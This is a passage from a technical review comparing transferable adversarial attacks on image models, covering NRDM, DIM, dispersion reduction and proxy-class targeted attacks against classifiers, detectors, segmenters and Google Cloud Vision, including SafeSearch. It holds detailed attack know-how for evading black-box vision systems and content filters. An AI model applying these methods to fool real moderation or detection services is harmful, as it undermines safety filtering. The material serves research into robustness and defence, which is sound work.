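*Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) reports similar evidence from attacks on malware detectors, with a neural network as the surrogate and a random forest, a very different kind of model, as the target. It divides an attack's success on the target by its success on the surrogate. This ratio was 19.4% higher on average for single-step FGSM than for PGD. However, the ratio is a poor measure of damage because it falls when an attack fools the surrogate more often, even if its success on the target stays the same.

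### NRDM against improved task-loss attacks

Improved task-loss attacks transferred much better, as in Xie and colleagues' tests. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, momentum reduced Inception-v4's accuracy from 82.0% to 47.1%, and the diverse inputs method (DIM) reduced it to 27.8%. Using VGG-16 as the surrogate for DIM instead lowered Inception-v4's accuracy further, to 15.2%.

The fairest comparison is therefore between attacks that all use VGG-16. The table gives the target's accuracy in per cent, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks.

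| Target | No attack | One large step | Iterated FGSM | With momentum | DIM | NRDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 95.3 | 30.1 | 69.4 | 16.9 | 12.9 | 5.1 |
| Inception-v4 | 97.7 | 34.0 | 75.3 | 18.7 | 15.2 | 6.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 96.1 | 36.6 | 79.5 | 24.9 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| VGG-19 | 85.5 | 9.1 | 18.3 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 94.3 | 48.8 | 82.2 | 38.8 | 31.6 | 27.7 |
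| Inception-v3, ensemble adversarially trained | 90.2 | 53.5 | 80.9 | 42.5 | 32.1 | 54.2 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble adversarially trained | 96.9 | 72.8 | 91.5 | 64.2 | 56.3 | 75.3 |

On Inception-v3, NRDM left fewer than half as many correct answers as DIM did. But DIM, which still maximises cross-entropy, reduced accuracy by 56.5 percentage points more than iterated FGSM did, compared with 64.3 for NRDM. Comparing NRDM only with iterated FGSM would therefore overstate the benefit of the label-free objective, because most of the improvement was available without it.

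Adding momentum and random resizing to NRDM barely changed accuracy, which went from 5.1% to 4.9% on Inception-v3 and from 15.6% to 16.0% on ResNet-152. The same additions make a large difference to task-loss attacks. This suggests that they correct for overfitting to the surrogate's decision, which NRDM doesn't use.

NRDM also pushed the correct label further down the target's ranking of classes than DIM did. The correct label was among Inception-v3's five most likely classes for 10.2% of NRDM's images and 35.5% of DIM's. Naseer and colleagues suggest that a task-loss attack tends to move an image into a neighbouring class, whereas a feature attack moves it away from its original class in no particular direction. If so, top-1 accuracy understates how much a feature attack changes what a model detects in an image.

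### Where NRDM loses

DIM beat NRDM on three of the seven targets. One was VGG-19, which is nearly the same as the surrogate, VGG-16, so a perturbation that overfits to the surrogate should still work on it.

The other two had undergone ensemble adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial examples from several other networks. DIM reduced the first to 32.1% accuracy, but NRDM reduced it only to 54.2%, slightly worse than a single large step. Naseer and colleagues attribute DIM's advantage to its use of information about the decision boundary. They didn't test that explanation, and one might have expected the opposite result, because such training usually uses examples made by maximising the task loss.

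The feature attack lost to DIM by less in the 2020 rerun. On the same two classifiers, Naseer and colleagues reported 40.2% and 58.0% for the feature attack, against 31.8% and 53.7% for DIM. The feature attack was slightly ahead on top-5 accuracy. Its result on the first classifier had improved by 14 points, even though the layer, the budget and the number of steps were the same. The reason may be that the 2020 algorithm uses a separate step size instead of the full-budget step. Either way, a gap of a few points between two attacks in a single paper doesn't mean much.

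NRDM also transferred less well than momentum between two small CIFAR-10 classifiers with a budget of 8. Momentum reduced the target's accuracy to 16.6%, and NRDM reduced it to 24.0%, about the same as a single large step. The surrogate was a small convolutional network, so NRDM couldn't benefit from VGG-16's features. On handwritten digits, with a much larger budget, NRDM did better, reducing accuracy to 23.5% compared with momentum's 48.2%.

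### Unequal numbers of steps

In these experiments, NRDM ran for 100 steps and the iterated task-loss attacks ran for ten. Naseer and colleagues used different step counts because, when they plotted accuracy against the number of steps, momentum and DIM reached full strength within ten, iterated FGSM got weaker with more steps, and NRDM kept improving. Running the task-loss attacks for longer would therefore not have closed the gap.

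The comparison is still uneven, because an attacker with time for 100 gradients could use them differently. DIM can average the gradients of several randomly resized copies of the image at each step, and ten steps with ten copies each would also take 100 gradients. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an expanded version of the 2022 evaluation, shows that using more copies helps. From Inception-v3 to ResNet-50, random resizing and padding succeeded 65.4% of the time with one copy per step and 76.5% with 20. However, each NRDM gradient takes less computation than a full pass, because it goes through only about half of VGG-16's convolutional layers.

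NRDM can still overfit, although Naseer and colleagues claim that it can't because it measures its loss against the clean image. The features come from one network, and an attack can distort them in ways that no other network shares. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes a more recent, targeted attack that aligns an image's features with those of another image. Its average success against six commercial models that take images and text rose from 69.5% at 100 steps to 85.5% at 300, then fell to 82.5% at 400. With 100 image pairs per model the decline is small, but success had stopped improving.

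### What unfair comparisons had hidden

Other researchers had also been misled by comparing attacks that used different numbers of copies per step. Several newer attacks used many copies and beat older ones that used a single copy. For example, variance tuning (VT), which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, succeeded 68.6% of the time from Inception-v3 to ResNet-50 with 20 copies, compared with 65.4% for random resizing with one. When both used 20 copies, random resizing was ahead by almost eight percentage points. Zhao and colleagues found that random resizing, an early method, beat all four of the later input transformations they tested when every attack used the same number of copies.

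They also found that comparing all attacks at the same number of steps is unfair. Momentum attacks peaked within ten steps and could then get worse, while other kinds of attack hadn't yet converged at ten. In their main evaluation, they therefore ran momentum attacks for ten steps and the other iterative attacks for 50. They recommend plotting success against the number of steps, so that readers can see whether an attack has stopped improving or begun to overfit.

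Zhao and colleagues' results for feature attacks are less favourable to the label-free objective than NRDM's were. They tested AA, which uses only a plain feature loss. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, AA fooled DenseNet-121 61.8% of the time, compared with 79.6% for PGD with ordinary cross-entropy. On Inception-v3, both attacks succeeded about 43.5% of the time. Zhao and colleagues conclude that AA does badly because it ignores cross-entropy.

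The choice of surrogate is at least as likely an explanation. AA used features from ResNet-50, which Naseer and colleagues had found to transfer poorly, whereas NRDM's good results on ImageNet photographs all came from VGG-16. The attacks also differ in design, since AA's original version moves the features towards those of another image instead of just away from the clean ones. Neither study ran both plain feature distortion and a well-tuned task-loss attack on several surrogates, which would be needed to settle the question.

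AA did more damage than PGD when Zhao and colleagues measured how far the correct label fell in the target's ranking of all 1,000 classes. On DenseNet-121, the label's average position was 43rd under AA and 19th under PGD, even though AA fooled the model less often. On Inception-v3, where the success rates were equal, the positions were 20th and 10th. So AA apparently left more images correctly classified but pushed the correct label much further down the ranking for some of the rest. This matches the top-5 results for NRDM and is a reason not to judge an objective by success rate alone.

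The best feature attacks in the evaluation were FIA and NAA, which succeeded against DenseNet-121 about 97% of the time. They target the features that matter most to the surrogate's classification, which they find by tracing the classifier's score for the correct class back to the middle layer. This requires both a label and a working head. TAP and ILA, which also did well, combine a feature objective with cross-entropy. All four attacks distort features, but none is label-free. Their success shows that middle-layer features are a good place to attack and that the task loss is a good guide to which ones to change.

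Middle layers were also the best choice for ResNet-50. In all four attacks that disrupt a single layer, the second of its four blocks always gave the best transfer, and the last was much worse than the earlier ones.

The surrogate alone can make as much difference as any of these objectives. In the 2023 version, one method smooths ResNet-50's activation functions and rescales its internal connections, which reduces the network's accuracy to 34.9%. Cross-entropy attacks computed on this modified network fooled DenseNet-121 99.5% of the time, compared with 79.6% for the original. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 did slightly worse than the original against DenseNet-121 (77.7%) but far better against a vision transformer (73.3%, compared with 21.2% for the original). *Defense That Attacks* (2025) warns that widespread adversarial training could therefore give attackers better surrogates.

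### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues reran more than 100 attacks with a common budget of 16. Untargeted iterative attacks ran for ten steps. They used momentum and a ResNet-50 surrogate unless a method required something else. The table shows the best attack in each of their six families, with four simple attacks for comparison. The figures are success rates in per cent, so higher means a stronger attack. The average covers eight ordinary models and five defences, and it includes the surrogate.

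| Attack | What it changes | Average | Vision transformer (ViT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | Nothing | 27.7 | 7.5 |
| One large step | Number of steps | 30.3 | 11.9 |
| Momentum | Running sum of gradients | 38.3 | 14.5 |
| DIM | Random resizing and padding | 49.6 | 27.5 |
| BFA | Objective: weighted features | 71.6 | 52.7 |
| MBA | Several surrogates | 74.1 | 53.7 |
| LTP | A trained network generates the perturbation | 75.1 | 53.5 |
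| MEF | Search for flat regions of high loss | 77.5 | 68.4 |
| DRA | Surrogate: further training | 86.4 | 75.3 |
| OPS | Many transformations of image and surrogate | 91.2 | 90.6 |

Feature objectives no longer give the best transfer between classifiers. BFA does far better than DIM, the strongest task-loss attack in NRDM's comparison, but MEF, DRA and OPS all outperform BFA while still maximising cross-entropy. Improving the surrogate or the way an attack samples its gradients has helped this kind of transfer more than replacing the loss.

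Wang and colleagues warn against reading too much into comparisons between families, because an attacker can combine them, for example by using OPS's transformations with BFA's objective. Attacks that run for the same number of steps also differ in how much computation they need. Many recent ones compute gradients for many altered copies at every step, and the researchers ask future studies to report that computation.

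Ten steps may also be too few for some feature attacks. From ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, FIA succeeded 40.2% of the time in this benchmark and DIM 57.1%. In Zhao and colleagues' evaluation, which gave both attacks 50 steps, FIA did better, with 88.4% against 69.8% for random resizing. Other settings also differed, possibly including the surrogate's exact weights, but such a large reversal shows that a ranking of objectives can depend heavily on the set-up.

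The benchmark has no result for NRDM, and BFA is not a substitute because it derives its feature weights from a task-loss attack. LTP is the closest test of the label-free objective. It trains a generator, a network that turns any image into an adversarial one in a single pass. The training objective is solely to increase the distance between the surrogate's features for the clean and altered images. LTP ranked first among the generators, ahead of CDTP, which uses a form of classification loss and averaged 69.6%.

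Zhao and colleagues tested what appears to be the same method under the name GAPF. It fooled Inception-v3 99.2% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a generator trained on an improved cross-entropy loss. Against a vision transformer, the cross-entropy generator did better, with 82.1% to GAPF's 72.5%. Plain feature distance can therefore compete with a task loss even when both models are classifiers, but which works better depends on the target.

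## Image classifiers used against detectors, segmenters and Google's vision service

Label-free attacks should be most useful when the attacker has no surrogate for the target's task. Anyone can download an ImageNet classifier, so researchers have tested whether perturbations made on one, with either a task-specific or a label-free objective, also cause errors in models that detect objects, label pixels or read text.

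### NRDM against detectors and segmenters

Naseer and colleagues used NRDM, which distorts VGG-16's features, to perturb the validation photographs of COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. They tested the detector RetinaNet on the perturbed images. They also perturbed 233 street scenes to test the segmenter SegNet. In 2020, Naseer and colleagues added Mask R-CNN, which draws both a box and an outline around each object. The table shows mAP at an overlap threshold of 0.5 for RetinaNet and Mask R-CNN, and the percentage of pixels labelled correctly for SegNet.

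| Target | Clean | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 53.78 | 22.75 | 5.16 |
| Mask R-CNN, boxes | 59.5 | 31.8 | 9.7 |
| Mask R-CNN, outlines | 56.8 | 29.4 | 8.8 |
| SegNet | 79.70 | 52.48 | 32.59 |

Simple image clean-up hardly helped. With JPEG compression, RetinaNet scored between 4.3 and 4.7 at a budget of 16, slightly worse than with no defence. The strongest smoothing raised its score to 9.6 but lowered its score on clean images to 42.8.

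These large drops show that a label-free attack on a classifier's features can severely degrade a detector's performance. But neither paper ran a task-loss attack alongside NRDM in these tests, so the results don't show whether a task-loss attack on the same classifier would have done less damage.

### A defence for several tasks

Adversarial training normally protects one model on one task, because it uses that task's loss. In the 2020 paper, Naseer and colleagues used their label-free attack to train a defence without this limit. Their purifier is a network that cleans an image before another model sees it. Each round of training has two parts:

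1. The attack perturbs a photograph so that its VGG features move far from the clean ones.
2. The purifier learns to produce an image whose VGG features are close to the clean ones again. Two further loss terms keep its pixels close to the original and its texture natural.

No step uses a label, so the same purifier can protect a classifier, a detector or a segmenter without retraining. In the hardest classification test, the attack combined DIM with translation invariance and used several surrogates. It fooled an adversarially trained classifier 82.6% of the time when an earlier denoiser, HGD, cleaned the images first, but 31.9% of the time when the purifier did. In another test, an attack with a budget of 16 reduced Mask R-CNN's box score from 59.9 to 8.1, and the purifier brought it back to 50.3. The purifier also lowered the score on clean images by 5.5 points.

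The purifier did worse in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues than in the 2020 test. A plain momentum attack from ResNet-50 succeeded against it 58.5% of the time, compared with 17.9% against HGD. The purifier may have done better in 2020 partly because the classifier behind it was already robust.

The Mask R-CNN test also allows a rough comparison of objectives. Its attack, CDA, is the generator that Wang and colleagues list as CDTP, trained here with a classification loss on ResNet-152. At a budget of 16, CDA reduced Mask R-CNN's scores to 8.1 for boxes and 7.3 for outlines, while NRDM reduced them to 9.7 and 8.8. At a budget of 8, NRDM was slightly stronger. This is weak evidence because the surrogates and methods differ, but it does not suggest that a classification loss is useless against a detector.

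### Dispersion reduction

Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, proposed a different label-free objective and compared it with task-loss attacks. They reasoned that objects are hard to recognise in a low-contrast photograph, and that lowering the "contrast" of a network's features should have a similar effect on any later layers, whatever their task.

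The attack measures contrast as the standard deviation of all the numbers in one middle layer's output. It uses the usual PGD procedure, but changes the pixels to reduce this standard deviation. In VGG-16 it uses conv3.3, the same layer as NRDM.

Unlike feature distortion, the standard deviation normally has a non-zero gradient at the clean image, so the attack needs no random start. The attack always pulls features towards their mean, so its direction isn't random.

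Lu and colleagues support the method with an argument about a linear head. Let z be a list of n features with mean m, and let w be the head's weights for one class. Moving the features by a step a down the gradient of their standard deviation gives

z' = z − a · (z − m) / ((n − 1) · Std(z))

Multiplying by w gives the change in that class's score:

change in score = −a · Cov(w, z) / Std(z)

The covariance is positive if the class puts its larger weights on the features that are above average. Lu and colleagues argue that this must hold for the correct class, because its score is high, and so the attack must lower that score. Their published formula is too large by a factor of 2√(n − 1) because of an error in the derivative of the standard deviation. The error affects the size of the change in the score but not its sign. *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion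 Reduction*, an earlier paper by the same group (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019), has the correct derivative.

A more serious gap is that the attack also lowers the scores of wrong classes whose weights match the features. Suppose three features have values 4, 2 and 0. Shrinking them halfway to their mean gives 3, 2 and 1, and shrinking them fully gives 2, 2 and 2.

| Class | Weights | Score on clean features | Halfway to the mean | Fully flat |
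|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1, 0, −1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Cat | 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Fox | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If dog and cat are the only classes, dog stays ahead until both scores reach zero. The classifier becomes less confident, but its answer doesn't change. In general, each class's score moves the same fraction of the way towards the score it would have on flat features. If those final scores are all equal, the ranking doesn't change until all the classes tie.

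The prediction changes only when another class has a higher flat score, as fox does here. Fox's score depends on the features' average level, not their pattern, so its covariance is zero and the attack does not change it. A high score therefore does not guarantee a positive covariance.

The gap may matter less for detectors, because many of them report an object only if its score exceeds a threshold or the score of a "background" class. Lowering every object's score can therefore make objects disappear even if their ranking stays the same. Sample images in the supplement by Lu and colleagues show objects vanishing from detectors' and segmenters' outputs. But the argument also assumes that the attacker can change the features directly and that a linear head comes next, whereas the attacker changes pixels and many non-linear layers follow conv3.3.

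### Results on detectors and segmenters

Lu and colleagues used three ImageNet classifiers, VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152, to make perturbations with a budget of 16. They attacked five detectors: YOLOv3, RetinaNet, SSD, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN. The paper also names three segmenters but reports results for only two, DeepLabv3 and FCN. The researchers used 1,000 images each from COCO and PASCAL VOC.

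The baselines were PGD, momentum, DIM, and DIM with translation invariance, all maximising the classifier's cross-entropy. COCO and VOC photographs have no ImageNet labels, and the paper doesn't explain what the baselines used instead. The surrogate's own prediction would be the obvious choice.

Dispersion reduction left an average of 12.8 mAP across surrogates, detectors and datasets, compared with 16.7 for the best baseline, DIM with translation invariance. For segmentation it left an average of 20.0 mIoU, compared with 25.9 for DIM. Both averages are about 23% lower than the baseline's, but the paper's introduction claims 52% lower mAP and 31% lower mIoU.

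The paper doesn't show how it calculated the 52%. The nearest match comes from a separate test on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, which used the targets' predictions on clean images as ground truth. The averages there were 7.4 for dispersion reduction and 11.2 for the baseline. The difference of 3.8 is 51% of dispersion reduction's score, but "lower" should mean relative to the baseline's score, which gives 34%.

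Even 23% overstates the advantage, because the paper's baseline averages pool two runs with different settings. Dispersion reduction ran for 100 steps of size 4. The baselines ran once with that setting and once with 20 steps of size 1 (1.6 with translation invariance). Counting only the 100-step runs, the best baselines average 14.7 mAP and 23.3 mIoU, so dispersion reduction is ahead by 13% for detection and 14% for segmentation. On the ImageNet photographs, the same correction reduces the gap from 34% to 22%.

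The next table gives the average mAP over the five detectors and two datasets, calculated from the published scores. A lower mAP means a stronger attack. All the attacks ran for 100 steps of size 4.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 13.5 | 19.6 | 29.0 |
| Momentum | 11.8 | 17.7 | 26.0 |
| DIM | 11.9 | 14.9 | 23.0 |
| DIM with translation invariance | 11.9 | 13.7 | 18.6 |
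| Dispersion reduction | 9.8 | 11.1 | 17.5 |

One of the scores behind DIM's average for Inception-v3 looks like a misprint, but this doesn't affect the comparison with the best baseline.

Dispersion reduction performs best with every surrogate, so the label-free objective seems to help. It beats the best task-loss attack by about two and a half points with ResNet-152, two with VGG-16 and one with Inception-v3.

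The choice of surrogate matters much more than the choice of objective. Replacing Inception-v3 with VGG-16 improves PGD by 15.5 points, whereas replacing PGD with dispersion reduction on VGG-16 adds only 3.7. PGD on VGG-16 also beats dispersion reduction on Inception-v3 for all five detectors, on both COCO and VOC.

Dispersion reduction beat every baseline in 25 of 30 detection tests. All five losses were on YOLOv3, one of the five detectors tested. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and COCO images, the momentum attack lowered YOLOv3 to 19.0 mAP, while dispersion reduction lowered it only to 19.8. In segmentation, dispersion reduction was best in 10 of 12 tests by the published scores, although the paper counts 11.

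The main tables leave out clean scores, so they don't show whether YOLOv3 was harder to damage or more accurate to begin with. YOLOv3 is the only one of the five models with a DarkNet encoder. RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN use ResNet-50, and SSD uses MobileNet.

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) used detectors and segmenters as surrogates and concluded that the encoder affects transfer more than the task does. Perturbations transferred between models with similar architectures regardless of task, including between encoders of the same type but different depths. Similarity can't explain all of Lu and colleagues' results, though. PGD on VGG-16 did more damage than PGD on ResNet-152 to all three detectors built on ResNet-50, even though ResNet-152's architecture is the closest to theirs. VGG-16 was also the best source of perturbations in Naseer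 and colleagues' tests of transfer between classifiers.

Combining the three surrogates added little. In the supplement, Lu and colleagues reduced the dispersion of all three networks' features at once. On COCO, this lowered YOLOv3 to 19.2 mAP, compared with 19.8 when they used VGG-16 alone, but the attack on RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN was slightly weaker.

### Which features to flatten

Lu and colleagues recommend attacking middle layers, where the attack reduced the standard deviation most. In VGG-16, reducing it in these layers did more damage to detectors and segmenters than reducing it in early or late ones. An attacker can use the size of the drop to choose a layer, because measuring it requires only the surrogate.

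For ResNet-152, the best layer to attack depended on the type of target. Jia and colleagues compared one early, one middle and one late layer on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The middle layer worked best against two other classifiers, but the late layer worked best against both detectors. Attacking the late layer left RetinaNet with 20.5 mAP and YOLOv3 with 38.5, compared with 29.5 and 41.6 for the middle layer. The later experiments used the middle layer of ResNet-152, so they may understate how well dispersion reduction works with that surrogate.

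The supplement also tests partial versions of the attack. Reducing the spread of only the highest 20% of VGG-16's feature values was much weaker, leaving YOLOv3 with 44.6 mAP, compared with 21.2 for the whole layer. This means the attack doesn't work simply by evening out the strongest responses. Restricting both the targeted features and the perturbation to a box half the image's height and width, placed where the responses were strongest, was almost as effective as the full attack and reduced YOLOv3 to 21.6 mAP.

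### The number and size of the steps

The two runs of each baseline show how much the step settings matter. On COCO with VGG-16, going from 20 steps of size 1 to 100 steps of size 4 lowered YOLOv3's score under PGD from 33.5 to 21.6. The average score under PGD across all detectors, surrogates and both datasets fell from 31.5 to 20.7. That drop of nearly 11 points is more than five times the gap between dispersion reduction and the best baseline at 100 steps.

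The supplement includes dispersion reduction with 20 steps of size 1, which allows a fairer comparison at the lower setting. This table averages mAP on COCO over the three surrogates and the four detectors tested that way (all except SSD).

| Attack | 20 small steps | 100 larger steps |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 23.4 | 15.4 |
| Momentum | 19.9 | 13.8 |
| DIM | 15.2 | 12.1 |
| DIM with translation invariance | 14.6 | 11.4 |
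| Dispersion reduction | 10.9 | 9.7 |

Dispersion reduction's lead over the best baseline shrinks from 25% to 15% as the number of steps increases. It does most of its damage early, and on average 20 small steps of it do more damage than 100 larger steps of any baseline. This may be its main advantage for an attacker with little computing time.

Lu and colleagues also report that dispersion reduction at 20 steps beats the baselines at 500, but they tested this on four detectors that did not include YOLOv3. On YOLOv3, momentum with only 100 steps on VGG-16 left 19.0 mAP, a lower score and so a stronger attack than dispersion reduction at 20 steps, which left 21.2.

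The supplement compares all the attacks on YOLOv3 and DeepLabv3 at a budget of 8, with 20 steps of size 1. Dispersion reduction did best in five of the six tests, with scores 9% to 14% below the best baseline's. PGD did best in the other, on YOLOv3 with Inception-v3 as the surrogate.

### Why more steps helped

Between classifiers, a plain iterative attack often transfers less well as the number of steps increases, as Dong and colleagues also found. Lu and colleagues saw no such decline on detectors, even at 500 steps, and concluded that the attack doesn't overfit when the task changes. If so, maximising a classifier's task loss would be a more reliable way to attack models for other tasks than to attack other classifiers, which would be surprising.

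Step size offers a simpler explanation. In their tests between classifiers, Naseer and colleagues made the steps smaller when they used more of them, but Lu and colleagues increased both the number of steps and their size. The longer runs by Lu and colleagues therefore probably produced larger perturbations as well as better-optimised ones.

*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that the effect of taking more steps depends on step size, even when the task stays the same. In targeted attacks on classifiers with a budget of 20, many steps of size 5 transferred worse than a few. With much larger steps, taking more of them improved transfer, and the best step size was about 15. The paper suggests that small steps let the attack settle into a solution that works only on the surrogate, while large steps keep it exploring.

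Running improved attacks for more steps can also help them transfer between classifiers. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) tested DIM with translation invariance, with and without the paper's own addition, at ten step sizes from 1.6 to 16. Using 50 steps instead of 10 raised success against undefended classifiers by 6.9% on average. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, compared 20 task-loss attacks and found that most benefited from more steps, though not always.

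These results can be explained without a special rule for transfer between tasks, though one could still exist. Lu and colleagues don't state the step size in their test with up to 500 steps. A direct test would keep the step size fixed and give the same perturbed images to a classifier and a detector. If only the classifier recovered as the number of steps increased, the difference in task would be the likely reason.

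### Google Cloud Vision

The open detectors and segmenters have known architectures, and many of their encoders are closely related to the surrogates. The commercial service Google Cloud Vision is a stricter test because its models and training data are secret. Jia and colleagues attacked four of its functions: labelling images, detecting objects, flagging explicit content (SafeSearch) and reading text. They used 100 images for each function, with a budget of 16. Lu and colleagues later published the same results.

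Google's labels differ from those in public datasets, so the researchers treated the service's output on each clean image as correct. Every function therefore scores 100 on clean images. The table shows the scores after the attacks. The label and SafeSearch rows give accuracy in per cent, the word row gives the percentage of words read correctly, and the other two rows give average precision for boxes around objects and text.

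| Function | Momentum, VGG-16 | DIM, VGG-16 | Dispersion reduction, VGG-16 | Momentum, ResNet-152 | DIM, ResNet-152 | Dispersion reduction, ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 41 | 39 | 23 | 37 | 49 | 25 |
| Objects | 42.6 | 36.5 | 32.9 | 41.0 | 46.7 | 33.3 |
| SafeSearch | 62 | 57 | 35 | 61 | 60 | 31 |
| Finding text | 38.2 | 29.9 | 20.9 | 40.4 | 34.2 | 34.6 |
| Reading words | 15.9 | 16.1 | 4.1 | 17.4 | 15.1 | 9.5 |

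Dispersion reduction was strongest in nine of the ten comparisons. The SafeSearch test used pornographic images and counted an image as recognised if Google rated it likely or very likely to be adult content. With VGG-16, the service recognised 35% of the images after dispersion reduction and 57% after DIM. A gap of 22 images in 100 is unlikely to be due to chance, though smaller differences in the table could be.

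The task-loss attacks were also quite effective. DIM on VGG-16 changed Google's top label for 61% of the images and reduced the share of words it recognised correctly to 16%. Maximising a classifier's loss therefore carries over to text recognition to some extent, although naming objects seems to have little in common with reading.

However, the attacks used different optimisers, so the comparison changes the optimiser as well as the objective. Momentum and DIM moved each pixel by a fixed amount in each of 20 steps. Dispersion reduction used Adam, which averages past gradients and adapts the step size for each pixel. The papers don't give the number of steps for dispersion reduction.

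The open detectors give a rough idea of how much the step settings could matter. Going from 20 small steps to 100 larger ones lowered their average mAP by 19% under DIM and by 32% under momentum. With VGG-16, dispersion reduction leads DIM by only 10% on Google's object detection, so better step settings might have removed that lead. Its leads on labels and SafeSearch are about 40%, which is harder to explain by the settings alone. This comparison assumes that Google's models respond to step settings as the open detectors do.

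Later work confirms that tuning matters on this service. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Yao and Wang, 2024) tested attacks on Google's vision service with 100 images made on VGG-16. With the usual settings, five task-loss attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time on average. Without a new loss, adjusting settings such as the number and size of the steps added 11.6 percentage points, and further changes to the attacks added another 10.8. For comparison, dispersion reduction beat DIM by 16 points at changing Google's labels with VGG-16.

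Stronger task-loss attacks have also matched dispersion reduction's success on labels. *StyLess* (2023) used ResNet-50 and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and counted an attack as successful if it changed Google's top label. A baseline combining momentum with several image transformations succeeded 75.6% of the time, and the paper's improved version 85.2%. The 23% accuracy under dispersion reduction corresponds to a 77% success rate.

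Such comparisons between papers are rough because Google can change its models at any time and each study chooses its own images. For example, the usual attacks in Zhang and colleagues' test did far worse than momentum and DIM did in 2019 with the same surrogate. Labelling is also the Google function closest to the surrogates' own task, so the stronger task-loss attacks still need to be tested against SafeSearch and text recognition, where there is more reason to expect a label-free objective to help.

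## When the source and target have different classes or data

The attacks on Google's service were untargeted, so it didn't matter that Google's labels differed from the surrogate's. An attacker can always maximise the cross-entropy for whatever class the surrogate predicts. An ImageNet classifier assigns one of its 1,000 classes even to a page from a comic book, and the attack pushes the image away from that class. The loss then measures error on a task that the target doesn't perform.

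A targeted attack has a more basic problem. Its usual form makes the surrogate as confident as possible in the class that the attacker wants:

minimise −log p(wanted class | x')

If the surrogate's classes include "lizard" but not "snake", it outputs no probability for "snake", so an attacker who wants the target to predict "snake" has no loss to minimise for that class. Plain feature distortion doesn't help, because it moves the features away from those of the clean image but not towards any chosen class.

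### Proxy classes

Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer...?*, aim at a proxy instead. A proxy is one of the surrogate's classes that the target tends to interpret as the wanted class. They find it in four steps:

1. Take images from each of the surrogate's classes.
2. Send them, unaltered, to the target and record its answers.
3. For each surrogate class, count how often the target gives each answer. The resulting table is the class correspondence matrix.
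4. Look up the wanted class and choose a surrogate class whose images often receive that answer.

This works because a classifier has to assign one of its own classes even to an object it was never trained to recognise. For example, a target without a "lizard" class often labels lizards as snakes.

Building the matrix requires querying the target model, so this is not a pure transfer attack. The queries use only clean images, the attacker needs only the predicted class for each, and the same matrix can be reused for every later attack. Inkawhich and colleagues describe the number of queries as small, but in their largest experiment they ran the whole ImageNet validation set, 50,000 images, through a target model. An attacker could probably use fewer, because the patterns hardly changed between target architectures and most were intuitive enough to guess, such as small vehicles corresponding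 to large ones.

### Two ways to aim at a proxy

The researchers compared two objectives using the same surrogates and proxies. One is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for the proxy class, which the attack minimises with momentum.

The other is the feature distribution attack (FDA), which works on intermediate layers. For each chosen layer, the attacker first trains a small auxiliary classifier that reads the layer's features and estimates the probability that they come from an image of the proxy class. With f for a layer's features, the attack then maximises the average over the layers of

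p(proxy | f(x')) + η · ‖f(x') − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

The double bars denote the L2 norm. The probability term makes the features resemble those of the proxy class, and the distance term moves them away from those of the clean image.

The distance term alone would be a label-free objective, but here it has almost no weight. Inkawhich and colleagues set its weight, η, to 0.000001 for ResNet-50 and 0.00001 for DenseNet-121. Even if the features moved by their full length, the term would add at most 0.00001, while the probability can rise by up to 1. The term could influence the attack only where changing the pixels barely changes the probability.

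FDA also needs labelled images to train its auxiliary classifiers, so any advantage over cross-entropy probably comes from acting on several intermediate layers, not from avoiding labels. Each auxiliary classifier serves as an extra head, so the attack can use feature directions that the final head does not use.

### Results with disjoint classes

For two of the three tests, the researchers combined 150 ImageNet classes into 30 broad ones, such as "snake", and divided these into two sets of 15. They trained the surrogates on one set and the targets on the other. In Test 1, both sets contain dogs, cats and vehicles, but of different kinds. Test 2 is harder because the surrogates' set contains all the dogs, while the targets' set contains all the cats and road vehicles.

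The third test used ImageNet classifiers to attack classifiers trained on Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of place. Eight of its 20 pairs use a class that exists in both datasets, such as "carousel". The other 12 use related classes, such as "mountain tent" as a proxy for "campsite".

All the attacks had a budget of 16/255 and ran for ten steps of 2/255. They optimised each perturbation on a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 together, and added a VGG-16 for Places365. The targets covered six architectures in the first two tests and three in the last, and they classified every starting image correctly.

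The table gives averages over the pairs in each test, calculated from the published results. "Error" is the percentage of images that received any wrong answer, and "success" is the percentage that received the answer the attacker wanted.

| Test | Pairs | Cross-entropy, error | Cross-entropy, success | FDA, error | FDA, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 11 | 27.1 | 7.3 | 63.5 | 32.5 |
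| Test 2 | 10 | 27.1 | 5.2 | 54.5 | 21.1 |
| Places365, same class in both | 8 | 58.2 | 3.1 | 88.8 | 43.7 |
| Places365, related classes | 12 | 57.6 | 2.3 | 83.7 | 26.4 |

FDA had the higher targeted success in 40 of the 41 pairs. With small vehicles as the proxy, it made the targets in Test 1 classify 65.3% of images as "large vehicle", compared with 6.2% for cross-entropy.

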